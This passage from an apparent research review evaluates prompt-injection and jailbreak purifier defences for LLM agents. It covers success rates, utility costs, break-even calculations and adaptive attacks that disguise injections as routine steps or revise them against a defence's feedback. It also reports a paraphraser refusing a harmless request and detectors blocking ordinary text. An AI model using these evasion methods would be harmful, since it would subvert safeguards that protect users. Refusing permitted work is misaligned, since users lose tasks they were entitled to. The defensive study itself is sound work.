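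Hardened instructions lower o but leave every injection in place. Their effect also varied with the target. The ASR fell by 68.6 points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and to 1.4% on Qwen3-4B. The share of user tasks completed rose by 42.4 points on Gemini but fell by 16.9 points on Gemma 3 12B.

Retraining the target also lowers o. In a separate INFUSE test, Meta-SecAlign-70B had an ASR of 7.8%, compared with 29.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, the model it is based on. The identity suggests that putting a purifier in front of such a target would multiply the two reductions, but only if the injections that get through the purifier are not also the ones most likely to work on the target.

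The software around the model matters too. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded with their simple agent program and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, without changing the model. Only 102 (22%) succeeded again. Some of the drop would probably have occurred in the original program too, because the replay included only successes and an attack that works once may fail the next time. GPT-4o-mini completed only 20.5% of the user's tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, so some attacks may have failed because the agent was getting little done.

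### Do openness, size or capability predict the gain?

Whether a model's parameters are public says almost nothing about its undefended ASR in INFUSE. The seven open-weight models average 20.2% and the twelve closed ones 19.2%. Both groups vary widely, from 10.4% to 29.9% for the open-weight models and from 3.2% to 41.9% for the closed ones. (Without Claude Sonnet 4.6's curtailed runs, which produced the 3.2%, the closed average is 20.7%.)

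The gain from purification shows no clear difference between open and closed models. Of the two models on which rewriting seemed to backfire, GPT-4o-mini is closed and Qwen2.5-14B is open-weight. The Sanitizer reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to below 1% on all four of its targets. LLAMOS had one target of each kind, and its results are too inconsistent to support a conclusion.

A target model's size doesn't reliably predict its vulnerability either. In INFUSE, the larger Llama and Gemma models had lower ASRs than the smaller ones, but Qwen2.5-32B had a higher ASR than Qwen2.5-14B (25.7% versus 20.9%). On AgentDojo, 38% of attacks succeeded against the undefended Qwen3 32B and 21% against the 8B version, perhaps because the smaller model could carry out fewer of the attacker's tasks. The Sanitizer stopped nearly all attacks on both models, so it reduced ASR by almost twice as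 many percentage points on the larger one.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared ASR with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, and found a correlation of −0.28 across 16 models. The correlation between ASR and the average number of steps a model takes without an attack was about 0.50. With so few models, the 95% intervals run from roughly −0.7 to 0.25 and from about 0 to 0.8, so both results are consistent with no relationship. Within a single model, longer runs were no more likely to end in a compromise. Among OpenAI's models, ASR did not rise or fall steadily with capability. GPT-5 had an ASR of 26.3%, the newer GPT-5.4 had 12.6%, and the much weaker GPT-5 Nano had 8.4%.

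These correlations are for undefended models. A purifier cannot stop more attacks than would otherwise succeed, but five models are too few to show what else predicts how much it helps. A developer estimating the benefit for a particular target should first measure how often the attacks succeed against it without a purifier.

It would also help if papers reported s directly, by counting the injections that remain after purification. Das and colleagues did something close to this when they estimated CommandSans's ASR on Agent Security Bench. If every target receives the same documents, a tester can save the purified texts and reuse them on each new model. This is harder with agents, because different agents call different tools and so read different texts.

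### Filters on ten small open-weight models

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested ten open-weight models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Without defences, 94 prompts that they class as injections succeeded 71% of the time against Qwen3 1.7B, 63% against Gemma 3 1B, 34% against DeepSeek-R1 1.5B and 31% against Llama 3.2 1B. None of them succeeded against the other six models, which were all larger.

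Those zeros are a doubtful measure of safety. Phi-3 and Mistral 7B frequently returned nothing, and the test counts an empty response as a refusal. Jaiswal and colleagues warn that a model scoring zero may be unusable, but they attribute the empty responses to an internal safety mechanism. A technical failure seems at least as likely. In their jailbreak test, Qwen3 4B produced no usable answer to any of 73 prompts, and they report only 12 of these as timeouts.

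The ranking also changes on the jailbreak test. Llama 3.2 3B, which had scored zero on the injections, gave harmful answers to 36 of the 73 jailbreaks (49%), or 69% of the 52 it finished answering. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which had scored 34% on the injections, gave only one harmful answer.

Five defences were then tested on six of the models. The weakest was an input filter that looks for known phrases and patterns and can either reject a prompt or clean parts of it. With this filter, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 42% on Llama 3.2 3B. The best defence was a second model that checked each answer before the user saw it, which cut the ASR to zero on two models and to about 9.5% on Llama 3.2 1B.

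We cannot tell how much any of these defences helped, because the defended models faced a new set of 74 longer and more elaborate prompts for which there are no undefended results. Jaiswal and colleagues cite Qwen3 4B as a highly vulnerable model whose score a defence reduced to zero, but without a defence it had already scored zero on the injections and given no usable answers to the jailbreaks. They also report no test on harmless prompts. The results do support the narrower point that a filter based on known phrases misses many long jailbreaks, and misses more of them on some targets than on others.

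### Opposite changes behind one average

A purification defence against jailbreaks relies on the target model to refuse the request that remains after purification, which is why paraphrasing did little for Alpaca. The same change to a prompt can have opposite effects on other targets.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied a jailbreak that draws a revealing word as a picture made of keyboard characters. They ran it on 50 harmful requests with five targets, four closed and one open-weight, and counted only answers to which a judge model gave the highest rating for harm:

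| Target | No defence | Perplexity filter | Paraphrasing | Retokenization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 78% | 70% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 28% | 36% | 56% |
| Claude 2 | 52% | 50% | 8% | 30% |
| Gemini Pro | 76% | 76% | 52% | 86% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 18% | 30% | 32% |
| Average | 52% | 50% | 39% | 52% |

Retokenization did not change the average ASR, but its effect varied by model. ASR fell by 24 points on GPT-3.5 and 22 on Claude, and rose by 24 on GPT-4, 12 on Llama 2 and 10 on Gemini. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the added spaces act as a new typeface for the picture, which some models' safety training is less likely to catch. Paraphrasing was the best defence on average, but most of the reduction came from Claude, where it stopped 22 of the 26 successful attacks.

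Each request accounts for two percentage points in these results, so the rise from 32% to 36% on GPT-4 represents only two requests and means little. The changes of 20 points or more are harder to dismiss. They show no consistent difference between open-weight and closed models, since retokenization made the attack more effective on both GPT-4 and Llama 2.

### Why closed models are hard to compare

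A tester who downloads an open-weight model can keep the exact file. Nguyen and colleagues give a precise version code for each of their seven open-weight models, but a dated version for only two of their twelve closed models. They list nine of the others as "latest" and one by name alone, so someone who repeats the test next year may get a different model under the same name. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku before the researchers had run it without attacks, so it has no baseline for utility.

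Versions of one model can differ in ways that affect an attack. Jiang and colleagues tested whether three versions of GPT-4 could read short strings drawn as ASCII art. The two older versions read 2.1% and 3.3% correctly, and the newest read none.

Randomness adds to the problem. Nguyen and colleagues requested the least random setting for every model, but their software drops any setting that a provider does not support, so some models may have run with more randomness than others. Even when the setting applies, a provider's service may give different answers to the same prompt. When the purifier is also a closed model, as in PromptArmor, this randomness affects both factors in the identity. Wang and colleagues noticed that PromptArmor's results varied more for this reason.

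The provider may also run its own filter on the incoming text or the answer. If that filter stops a share b of the injections that survive purification, the identity becomes:

ASR = s × (1 − b) × o

An outsider sees only the final result and cannot tell which of the three factors changed. If a provider tightened its filter between the undefended and defended runs, the purifier would look better than it is.

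Closed models also give testers no gradients, which attacks such as GCG need. INFUSE can add GCG suffixes to its planted text, but Nguyen and colleagues optimised them on an open-weight Llama 3 8B, and a suffix may be much less effective on another model. Wang and colleagues left such attacks out of their evaluation partly because they are harder to mount on closed models. An open-weight target may therefore be tested with attacks built for it, while a closed one is tested only with attacks transferred from other models or written by hand. A lower ASR on the closed target would then not show that it is safer or that the purifier works better with it.

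### GPT-4o at 34.4% and at 8.3%

Wang and colleagues measured an ASR of 34.4% for an undefended GPT-4o on InjecAgent's plain attacks, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured 8.3% in what looks like the same test. Chance cannot explain the gap, since the benchmark has over a thousand cases and the 8.3% figure varied by only about 0.3 percentage points between repeated runs.

The emphatic attacks raised the ASR from 34.4% to 38.6% in the first test but lowered it from 8.3% to 3.8% in the second. GPT-4o evidently responded differently to the same kind of text, so a difference in scoring alone is unlikely to explain the different results.

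One possible cause is a difference in model version. Wang and colleagues used the May 2024 release. Bhagwatkar and colleagues name the August release in their results for AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, and probably used it here too. This pattern would appear if OpenAI had trained the August release to distrust orders to ignore earlier instructions.

The position of the planted text may also matter. Wang and colleagues put the user's request and the tool output together in the user's message, where the instructions a model should follow normally appear. If Bhagwatkar and colleagues passed the tool output through GPT-4o's separate channel for tools, that channel clearly marked the text as not coming from the user. GPT-4o might well treat an emphatic order there as suspicious.

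Neither paper discusses the discrepancy, and the published figures are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Doing so would take only four runs of the benchmark, one for each combination of version and text position.

On GPT-4o, DataFilter lowered the ASR from 34.4% to 2.0%, and the Sanitizer lowered it from 8.3% to 0.3%. Because the starting rates differ, DataFilter's reduction is four times as large in percentage points (32 against 8), but the relative reductions are similar, at 94% and 96%. Whatever caused the difference in the undefended model's ASR seems to have had little effect on the share of successful attacks that each purifier stopped.

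### Targets current in late 2026

Purifier tests lag behind the models people use. Most injection results are for GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The newest target in INFUSE's rewriting test is a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model. INFUSE also includes GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with rewriting. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 only to estimate DataFilter's cost and delay. For jailbreaks, Hong and colleagues compared SmoothLLM and back-translation on models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

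By December 2026, the leading companies had replaced all of these with stronger models. For a purifier that runs separately, the estimates of s should carry over to a new target as long as the attacks stay the same, but the estimates of o will not. GPT-5's high ASR is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will ignore attacks the purifier misses.

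## What purification costs on clean inputs

Most inputs contain no attack, so nearly all the text a purifier processes is clean. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for agents' stored memories, found no paper on such defences that reported all three of lost accuracy, extra tokens and wrongly removed items. Purifier papers have much the same gap. Most report a utility score, which doesn't show why a task failed.

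### Deleted information

Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined why their Sanitizer lowers GPT-4o's benign utility on AgentDojo. They found nine user tasks on which utility dropped in at least two of three runs. They attribute two of these drops to the Sanitizer removing something the agent needed. In the other seven, they say, the necessary information was still there and the agent made a mistake.

The paper also gives two examples in which the Sanitizer flagged a harmless tool output. In the first, a user who has moved house wants to update an address and some standing orders, and a tool returns the user's own account number. Because this did not match the landlord's account number in the request, the Sanitizer treated it as a possible attempt to redirect money and returned an empty text. In the second, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the Sanitizer flags the bill, which contains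 an ordinary request for a bank transfer.

The same paper gives the Sanitizer's false-positive rate as 0%. The prompt used in these two cases may explain the conflict, because it calls for the removal of anything "potentially malicious", while the standard prompt mentions only injections unrelated to the user's task.

The verdict of "agent mistakes" on the other seven tasks is less convincing. Ordinary variation between runs makes some tasks fail more often and others less often, so it should not lower the average success rate much. Yet the average fell by 9 points in the paper's main results and by 15 in its detailed ones. The larger fall means about 14 fewer solved tasks out of 97, more than the nine tasks could account for. Rewriting a text may also mislead an agent even if every fact survives, for instance by changing the layout of a table. Comparing two sets of runs of the undefended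 agent, and counting the tasks that fail more often in the second, would show how many "agent mistakes" to expect without a purifier.

### Altered wording and extra refusals

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences on AgentDojo, alone and in combination, and recorded each one's output. The main target was Gemini 2.5 Flash. One defence, a paraphraser, reworded the user's own request in the traced runs.

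In one task, the user wants to post a question about hobbies to the largest Slack channel. The paraphraser changed "everybody write me" to "everyone send me". The agent posted the new wording, and the task failed because its check requires the exact text. In another, the paraphraser changed "Congrats" to "Congratulations". No colleague would mind either change, so the check exaggerates the harm. But similar rewording would be serious in a contract clause or a line of code.

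The paraphraser also sometimes returned a refusal instead of a reworded request. In one case the user wanted the agent to read a page about an event and message a colleague about the remaining seats. The agent received a statement declining to open web pages or send messages, and stopped before using any tool. Jain and colleagues had seen GPT-3.5 refuse to paraphrase harmful requests, where a refusal was welcome, but this request was harmless.

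With the paraphraser as the only defence, the agent solved 23 of 40 clean tasks, down from 32 without it, and the attack success rate fell only from 13.3% to 11.7%. Rewording the user's request is a poor choice in any case, because in a prompt injection the request is the one text the attacker has not touched. When Chen and colleagues kept the original request alongside the paraphrase in a stack of four defences, benign utility rose from 32.5% to 40.0% and the attack success rate did not rise.

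### Broken identifiers and formats

The clearest examples of broken identifiers in DefenseComposer came from Spotlighting, a defence that adds text instead of removing it. Spotlighting inserts an eight-character marker into outside text so that the target can recognise that text as untrusted. In one task it appended the marker to the file identifier "3". The agent passed the result to the file-editing tool, which reported that no such file existed. Exempting file identifiers from marking fixed the problem. A purifier that rewrites tool outputs needs the same exemption.

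Two defences used together can also break a text that either alone would have left usable. One task asks the agent to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. CommandSans, which deletes instructions addressed to an AI, skips texts shorter than eight characters, so it would normally skip this title. But Spotlighting ran first, and its markers made the title long enough for CommandSans to process. CommandSans then deleted "Help" as an instruction, and the agent wrote only "me". Running CommandSans first fixed the problem.

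In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the loss from a purifier that damages formats by design. In the attack they study, planted text imitates the structure of the surrounding data instead of containing instructions, so that part of a stranger's comment looks like a separate comment by the project's maintainer. Their purifier strips quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from fields that outsiders can write to.

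| Data format | ASR, without → with stripping | Benign utility, without → with stripping |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 31–43% → 0–3% | 81–85% → 68–72% |
| Web page elements | 33–100% → 0–27% | 98–100% → 67–81% |

All six closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, lost at least 10 points on JSON and 17 on web pages. The losses occur because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters as the attack, and even a stronger target cannot recover an address that the purifier has corrupted.

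Choi and colleagues also tried adding a random code to each field name or element identifier. When the attacker did not guess the code, this cut the ASR to between 0% and 3% on both formats. It did not reduce performance on clean web pages, and reduced it by at most 7 points on clean JSON. The method suits only data with named fields or identifiers, but for such data it is hard to justify stripping characters instead.

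### Time and tokens

Chen and colleagues also recorded the time and tokens that each defence used on clean tasks, as multiples of the undefended agent's:

| Defence | Clean tasks solved | ASR | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 of 40 | 13.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrasing | 23 of 40 | 11.7% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| PromptArmor | 29 of 40 | 9.2% | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| CommandSans | 29 of 40 | 8.8% | 7.6 | 2.9 |
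| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, an action checker and CommandSans | 2 of 40 | 0.0% | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The undefended agent took about 15 seconds per task, and PromptArmor increased this to over a minute and a half. CommandSans looks slower than it needs to be because this version calls a large model, whereas Das and colleagues built the original on a small classifier.

Time is a less reliable measure than tokens. Adding spotlighting to PromptArmor raised running time from 6.5 to 36 times the baseline but token use only from 1.7 to 2.0 times, so most of the extra delay probably came from the model provider's service. A short running time can also be a sign of failure. The stack of four defences ran faster than no defence but solved almost none of the tasks.

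That stack did much worse than any of its four defences alone. With a single defence, the agent solved between 58% and 73% of clean tasks. If the losses were independent, it should have solved about 40% with the full stack, but it solved 5%. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures to defences interfering with each other, which often left the agent unable to produce a valid tool call. The damage also depended on the target model. With the same stack, Qwen-Max solved 47.5% of clean tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 50%.

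Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that a clean run of AgentDojo with GPT-4o took 1,697 seconds with the Sanitizer, against 511 without a defence. On clean runs in two of the four environments, the Sanitizer was 1.2 times as fast as CaMeL. They also describe it as 2.5 times as fast, but that figure is for attacked runs in the same two environments.

Their token counts are harder to interpret. The Sanitizer's row shows an average of 2,036 input tokens per task, compared with 3,764 for the undefended agent. Adding a second model that reads every tool output is unlikely to nearly halve the total, so the row probably leaves out the agent's own tokens. If so, the complete system uses about 1.5 times as many input tokens as the undefended agent and 6.5 times as many output tokens. Output tokens matter more for speed and price, and there are many of them because the Sanitizer writes out every document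 again.

Cleaning by fixed rules reduces performance on clean inputs far less. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a program that neutralises hidden text in web pages added 3.1% to the delay. Together with a step that standardises unusual characters, it lowered the share of answerable questions by about 2 points. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026) found a similar loss from such measures, as the share of clean questions answered fell from 87.3% to 85.6%. The ASR fell from 27.9% to about 13%, but no further, because the rules remove hidden instructions but not visible ones. The rules also made one attack more successful. This attack breaks up its instruction with invisible characters, which left the target unable to read it, and only 1 of 109 attacks succeeded. After the program removed the characters, 35 succeeded.

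### How many attacks would justify the loss

Whether a purifier is worth its cost depends on how often attacks occur. Let p be the share of tasks that an attacker targets. Then:

Completed tasks = (1 − p) × benign utility + p × utility under attack

Compromised tasks = p × ASR

In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' main results for GPT-4o, the Sanitizer changes benign utility from 83.0% to 74.1%, utility under attack from 50.0% to 69.2%, and ASR from 57.7% to zero. If 1% of tasks are attacked, the agent completes 82.7% of all tasks without the Sanitizer and 74.0% with it. Per 1,000 tasks:

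| Share attacked | Change in completed tasks | Compromises prevented | Tasks lost per compromise prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −89 | 0.6 | 154 |
| 1% | −86 | 6 | 15 |
| 10% | −61 | 58 | 1 |
| 50% | +51 | 288 | none |

If L is the benign utility that the purifier loses and G the utility it gains under attack, both in points, the number of completed tasks breaks even at:

p = L ÷ (L + G) = 8.9 ÷ (8.9 + 19.1) ≈ 32%

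Few real agents face nearly that many attacks, so the Sanitizer would reduce the number of completed tasks for almost all of them. It can still be worth using, because a compromise can do more harm than a failed task. At p = 1%, the Sanitizer is worth using if one compromise does more harm than 15 failed tasks. That is easily true of an agent that can make payments, and probably false of one that only summarises news.

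### How firm the break-even point is

The estimate rests mostly on the difference between two benign utilities, 83.0 ± 5.3 and 74.1 ± 5.8. If the margins are standard deviations and the errors are independent, the difference is 8.9 ± 7.8 points. Within one standard deviation, the loss ranges from 1 to 17 points and the break-even point from 5% to 47%. At p = 1%, the Sanitizer could then reduce completed tasks by 9 to 164 per 1,000. If only the two tasks with proven deletions count against it, the loss is about 2 points and the break-even point is about 10%.

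The break-even point also depends on which of the paper's conflicting results one uses:

| Figures used | L | G | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 8.9 | 19.1 | 32% |
| Main results, with the Sanitizer's benign utility from the detailed results | 15.3 | 19.1 | 44% |
| Detailed results throughout | 15.3 | 7.1 | 68% |
| Repaired AgentDojo | 14.9 | 0.4 | 97% |

The detailed results seem more trustworthy than the main results, because the main table probably combines numbers from two sets of runs. It lists the undefended agent's utility under attack as 50.01 ± 2.59 and its ASR as 57.69 ± 3.07, while the detailed results have exactly the same margins with different averages, 60.87 and 34.22. According to the detailed results, at p = 1% the Sanitizer loses 151 completed tasks per 1,000 and prevents 3.4 compromises, or 44 lost tasks for each compromise prevented.

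The repaired benchmark's utility score also gives credit for runs in which the agent obeys the attacker, so better security can barely raise completion. This explains the benchmark's 97%, which would otherwise look absurd.

A purifier that loses less on benign inputs is much easier to justify. DataFilter loses about 2 points on them, which may be chance, and gains 26 under attack, so its break-even point is about 7%.

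### Frontier plots and averages

The calculation requires a value for p, which developers seldom know. A frontier plot can be drawn without one. It shows each defence as a point, with ASR on one axis and benign utility on the other. A defence is dominated if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The defences that are not dominated form the frontier, and a sensible developer would choose among them.

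In the DefenseComposer results, CommandSans narrowly dominates PromptArmor, with the same benign utility and an ASR 0.4 points lower. It no longer does so when token use is also counted, because PromptArmor uses far fewer tokens. Delimiters combined with a filter on the available tools, neither of which purifies the input, dominate both. This pair had a benign utility of 77.5% and an ASR of 0.4%, and used 40% fewer tokens than the undefended agent.

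The frontier also depends on how security is measured. When Chen and colleagues plotted ASR, benign utility and tokens, eight of the nine defended systems on the frontier used one or two defences. When they replaced ASR with the share of attacked runs in which the attack succeeded or the agent changed anything, six systems with three defences appeared on the frontier. The second measure also counts legitimate changes, so agents that do little score better on it.

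Frontiers also tend to favour systems that got lucky, because they pick the best of 66 systems when each had only 40 clean runs and one task is worth 2.5 points. The delimiter pair lost only 2.5 points of benign utility in the main test. Chen and colleagues then ran it on 40 further tasks, where the combined figures imply that it lost 15 points. It also lost 15 points with Qwen-Max and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A tester should therefore choose a system on one set of tasks and report its utility on another.

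Each point is usually an average, which can hide a use for which the purifier is unsuitable. In the Sanitizer's main results with GPT-4o, the benign loss averages about 3 points over AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and tau-bench. The loss was about 9 points on each of the first two, but there was an unexplained gain of 7 on tau-bench. The AgentDojo figure is also an average, over four environments. In the detailed results, the loss was 5 points in travel, 10 in the office, 15 in banking and 32 in Slack, where utility fell from 92% to 60%.

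A company that wants an agent for its Slack workspace should look at the figure of 32, which is far larger than the margins. It should also test its own target model, because the Slack loss was 30 points with Llama 3.3 70B and 6 with Qwen3 8B, while Qwen3 32B gained slightly. All three are open-weight models, so these differences can't be explained by whether a model is open or closed.

### Purifying only suspected inputs

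A purifier that runs only when something looks wrong does less damage to clean inputs. Kim and colleagues call the drawbacks of always-on protection the "over-defense dilemma". Their defence, CausalArmor, lets developers set how readily it purifies, from never to every time the agent proposes a risky action.

Suppose a detector triggers the purifier on a share h of attacked tasks and, by mistake, on a share a of clean ones. If false alarms are random, the benign loss falls from L to a × L, and the gain under attack falls from G to h × G. With h = 90%, a = 5% and the Sanitizer's main results, the break-even point drops from 32% to about 2.5%. At p = 1%, the agent loses about 3 completed tasks per 1,000 instead of 86, and the Sanitizer still prevents 5.2 of the 5.8 compromises.

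However, false alarms are unlikely to be random. The detector may flag a bill that asks for a transfer, and the purifier may then mishandle it for the same reason. In the worst case, every false alarm ruins a task, and the benign loss is 5 points instead of 0.4. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) examined a detector's false alarms on harmless prompts. Technical instructions made up 30%, discussions of security or software platforms 26%, words with several meanings 20%, and creative or role-play requests 16%. Software developers and security staff would therefore be affected most.

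The false-alarm rate must also be per task. An agent that reads ten documents, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of at least one. Even if the rate were 5% per task, about 85% of all alarms would be false at p = 1%, because clean tasks are much more common.

The response to an alarm matters as much as how often alarms occur. Datta and colleagues point out that blocking a flagged input amounts to a denial of service, so an attacker who only wants to keep a page from the user can plant something suspicious on it. *The Price of Safety* reports that a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5% in AgentDojo's original tests. In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) put a fast screening step in front of a small agent. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 4 out of 64, but solved clean tasks fell from 23 to 13 out of 32. At p = 1%, the screening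 step would lose more than 150 clean tasks for each compromise it prevented.

Good detectors can reduce performance on clean inputs much less. In *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, one detector reduced the share of clean questions that were answered by only about 1 percentage point, while another's false alarms reduced it by 10.

Detection also takes computation. CausalArmor has to run its smaller model before each risky action, but it makes all the comparisons in one batch, and Kim and colleagues report delays close to those of an undefended agent. CausalArmor skips the check for tasks that involve only reading.

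Purifying selectively lets some attacks through. An injection that makes the agent report a wrong meeting time leads to no risky action, so CausalArmor never purifies the text. Any missed attack reaches the target unchanged, however good the purifier is. The missed attacks may be the ones that look most like ordinary work. Of the errors sampled from the email detector's predictions of fully successful attacks, 44% were attacks it had missed, many of them disguised as routine meeting confirmations.

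## Testing against attackers who know the defence

Nearly all the attack success rates (ASRs) reported for purifiers come from static attacks, which someone wrote without regard to the purifier under test. An attacker who runs into the purifier can write other texts. If A is the set of all texts the attacker could use, then:

Static ASR = (cases in which one text chosen from A succeeds) ÷ (cases)

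Worst-case ASR = (cases in which at least one text in A succeeds) ÷ (cases)

The worst-case ASR cannot be lower than the static ASR and may be much higher. Nobody can try every text in A, but an adaptive attack searches for texts that beat the defence being tested, so its ASR is usually closer to the worst case. The adaptive ASR is still a lower bound on the worst case, because a better search might succeed more often.

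On a saturated benchmark, fixed attacks can succeed far less often than adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that AgentDojo's default attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, while an automated search for better wordings had a 75% success rate.

Static tests can also rank defences wrongly. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested two defences that add text to the prompt, a safety reminder and delimiters around the user's message, on Llama 3.1 8B. With one fixed jailbreak prompt per request, ASR was 8.0% with the reminder and 7.0% with the delimiters. When the attacker could revise the prompt and try up to ten times, ASR was 16.3% with the reminder and 31.3% with the delimiters. For prompt injection, *Defending against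 Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest ASR, averaged over the defences it tested on Qwen3-4B, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

Adaptive attacks also make it harder to predict how well a purifier will work on a new target. When the injections are fixed, the share that survives purification depends only on the purifier. An adaptive attacker looks for injections that both survive purification and succeed against the target, so the share that survives also depends on the target.

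### What an adaptive test has to specify

A purified system contains two models, the purifier and the target, and a test should state what the attacker knows about each. Knowledge of the purifier includes its instructions, the model that runs it and possibly its parameters. The attacker must also use that knowledge, as Jain and colleagues did when they attacked their own paraphraser. The attacker in the LLAMOS contest did not use it.

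That attack needed full access to the paraphraser, but other attacks do not. Das and colleagues had GPT-4 mark the instructions in an email so that a program could remove them. When the email also contained a message addressed to GPT-4, GPT-4 left the planted instruction unmarked. CommandSans uses a small classifier to avoid this failure.

Testers should also state what feedback the attacker gets. Some let the attacker see the agent's actions, a detector's confidence score or the text a purifier removed. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page may see none of this, and may not learn that the attack worked until the stolen data arrives.

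An attacker's budget covers the number of attempts and the computation behind them. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of both, and argue that a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. A single automated run can also understate the risk. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their attack on 100 requests with a new random seed, the total number of successes was the same, but about a quarter of the requests changed outcome, so each run had missed some requests on which the other succeeded.

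Automated attacks on text are less reliable than gradient attacks on images, so human testers are still useful. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving them full details of the defence, and urge researchers to try breaking their own defences by hand before publishing. Automated tools are improving, however. *PISmith* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to attack defended models without access to their internals. The PIArena benchmark includes an attack that revises its text using feedback from the defence, and Geng and colleagues report that leading defences are vulnerable to it.

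Finally, evaluators should state what the attack success rate (ASR) is a percentage of. If 1,000 submissions against one scenario include three successes, the ASR is 0.3% per submission and 100% per scenario. The per-scenario figure is the one that matters if the attacker can keep trying.

The main adaptive tests differ on all these points:

| Test | Told about the defence? | Feedback | Budget | What ASR counts |
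|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, automated search | in some tests | agent's output and a score | 800 queries per scenario | scenarios beaten |
| Nasr and colleagues, human contest | no | live view of the agent's actions | over 500 participants | scenarios beaten by anyone |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, final stage | yes | the defence's response | 10 rounds per case | cases beaten at any stage |
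| Das and colleagues, human contest | yes, except the parameters | the text that CommandSans removed | about 360 submissions in total | successful submissions |
| Bayoumi and colleagues | no | the reply, and the fact that it failed | 10 attempts per request | requests beaten |

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Three change the prompt, for instance by adding delimiters or repeating the user's request. Three retrain the target, four are detectors, and two rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. The ASRs originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but under adaptive attack the ASR exceeded 90% in most cases.

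None of the 12 was a purifier that rewrites or deletes text, so the result bears on purifiers only by analogy.

The results for AgentDojo include two closed targets, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, and two open-weight ones. Each cell gives the ASR of the stock attack and then of the automated search:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
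| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting (delimiters) | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

The closed-source Gemini was as easy to attack as the open-source Llama, so being closed-source did not alone protect a target, though GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. PIGuard stopped a substantial share of the adaptive attacks but also cut Gemini's benign utility from 74% to 39%. A detector that blocks so much ordinary text will probably block some attacks by accident.

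The analogy is closest for PromptArmor, which also depends on a model recognising an injection. Many of the successful injections looked like routine administrative steps, and the detectors could not flag them without also flagging more harmless text. PromptArmor would face the same problem. The analogy is weaker for a purifier that rewrites everything, because the attacker has to find an injection that still works after rewriting. That might be harder, but measuring how much harder would require a direct test.

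Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one contestant succeeded in each. The contestants' result pools the efforts of hundreds of people, while the search had one run per scenario, so it does not show that a typical person beats the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

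The contest also shows why success per submission is a poor measure. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 0.3% of submissions succeeded, yet contestants beat every challenge. For some targets, the rate was higher with a defence than without one, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it was 28.8% without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Differences in who submitted, and how often, may explain this better than the defence making attacks easier.

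### Three stages against PromptArmor and the Sanitizer

The most direct evidence on purifiers comes from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who tested PromptArmor and their own Sanitizer on AgentDojo's Slack environment. Each case went on to the next stage only if the attack had failed so far:

1. An attack that comes with AgentDojo.
2. Seven fixed templates that disguise the injection as harmless background information, some of them with an obvious decoy for the purifier to find.
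3. A language model that knows how the defence works and revises the injection for up to ten rounds, using the defence's feedback and examples of earlier successes and failures.

| Purifier | Stage 1 | Added at stage 2 | Added at stage 3 | Cumulative ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

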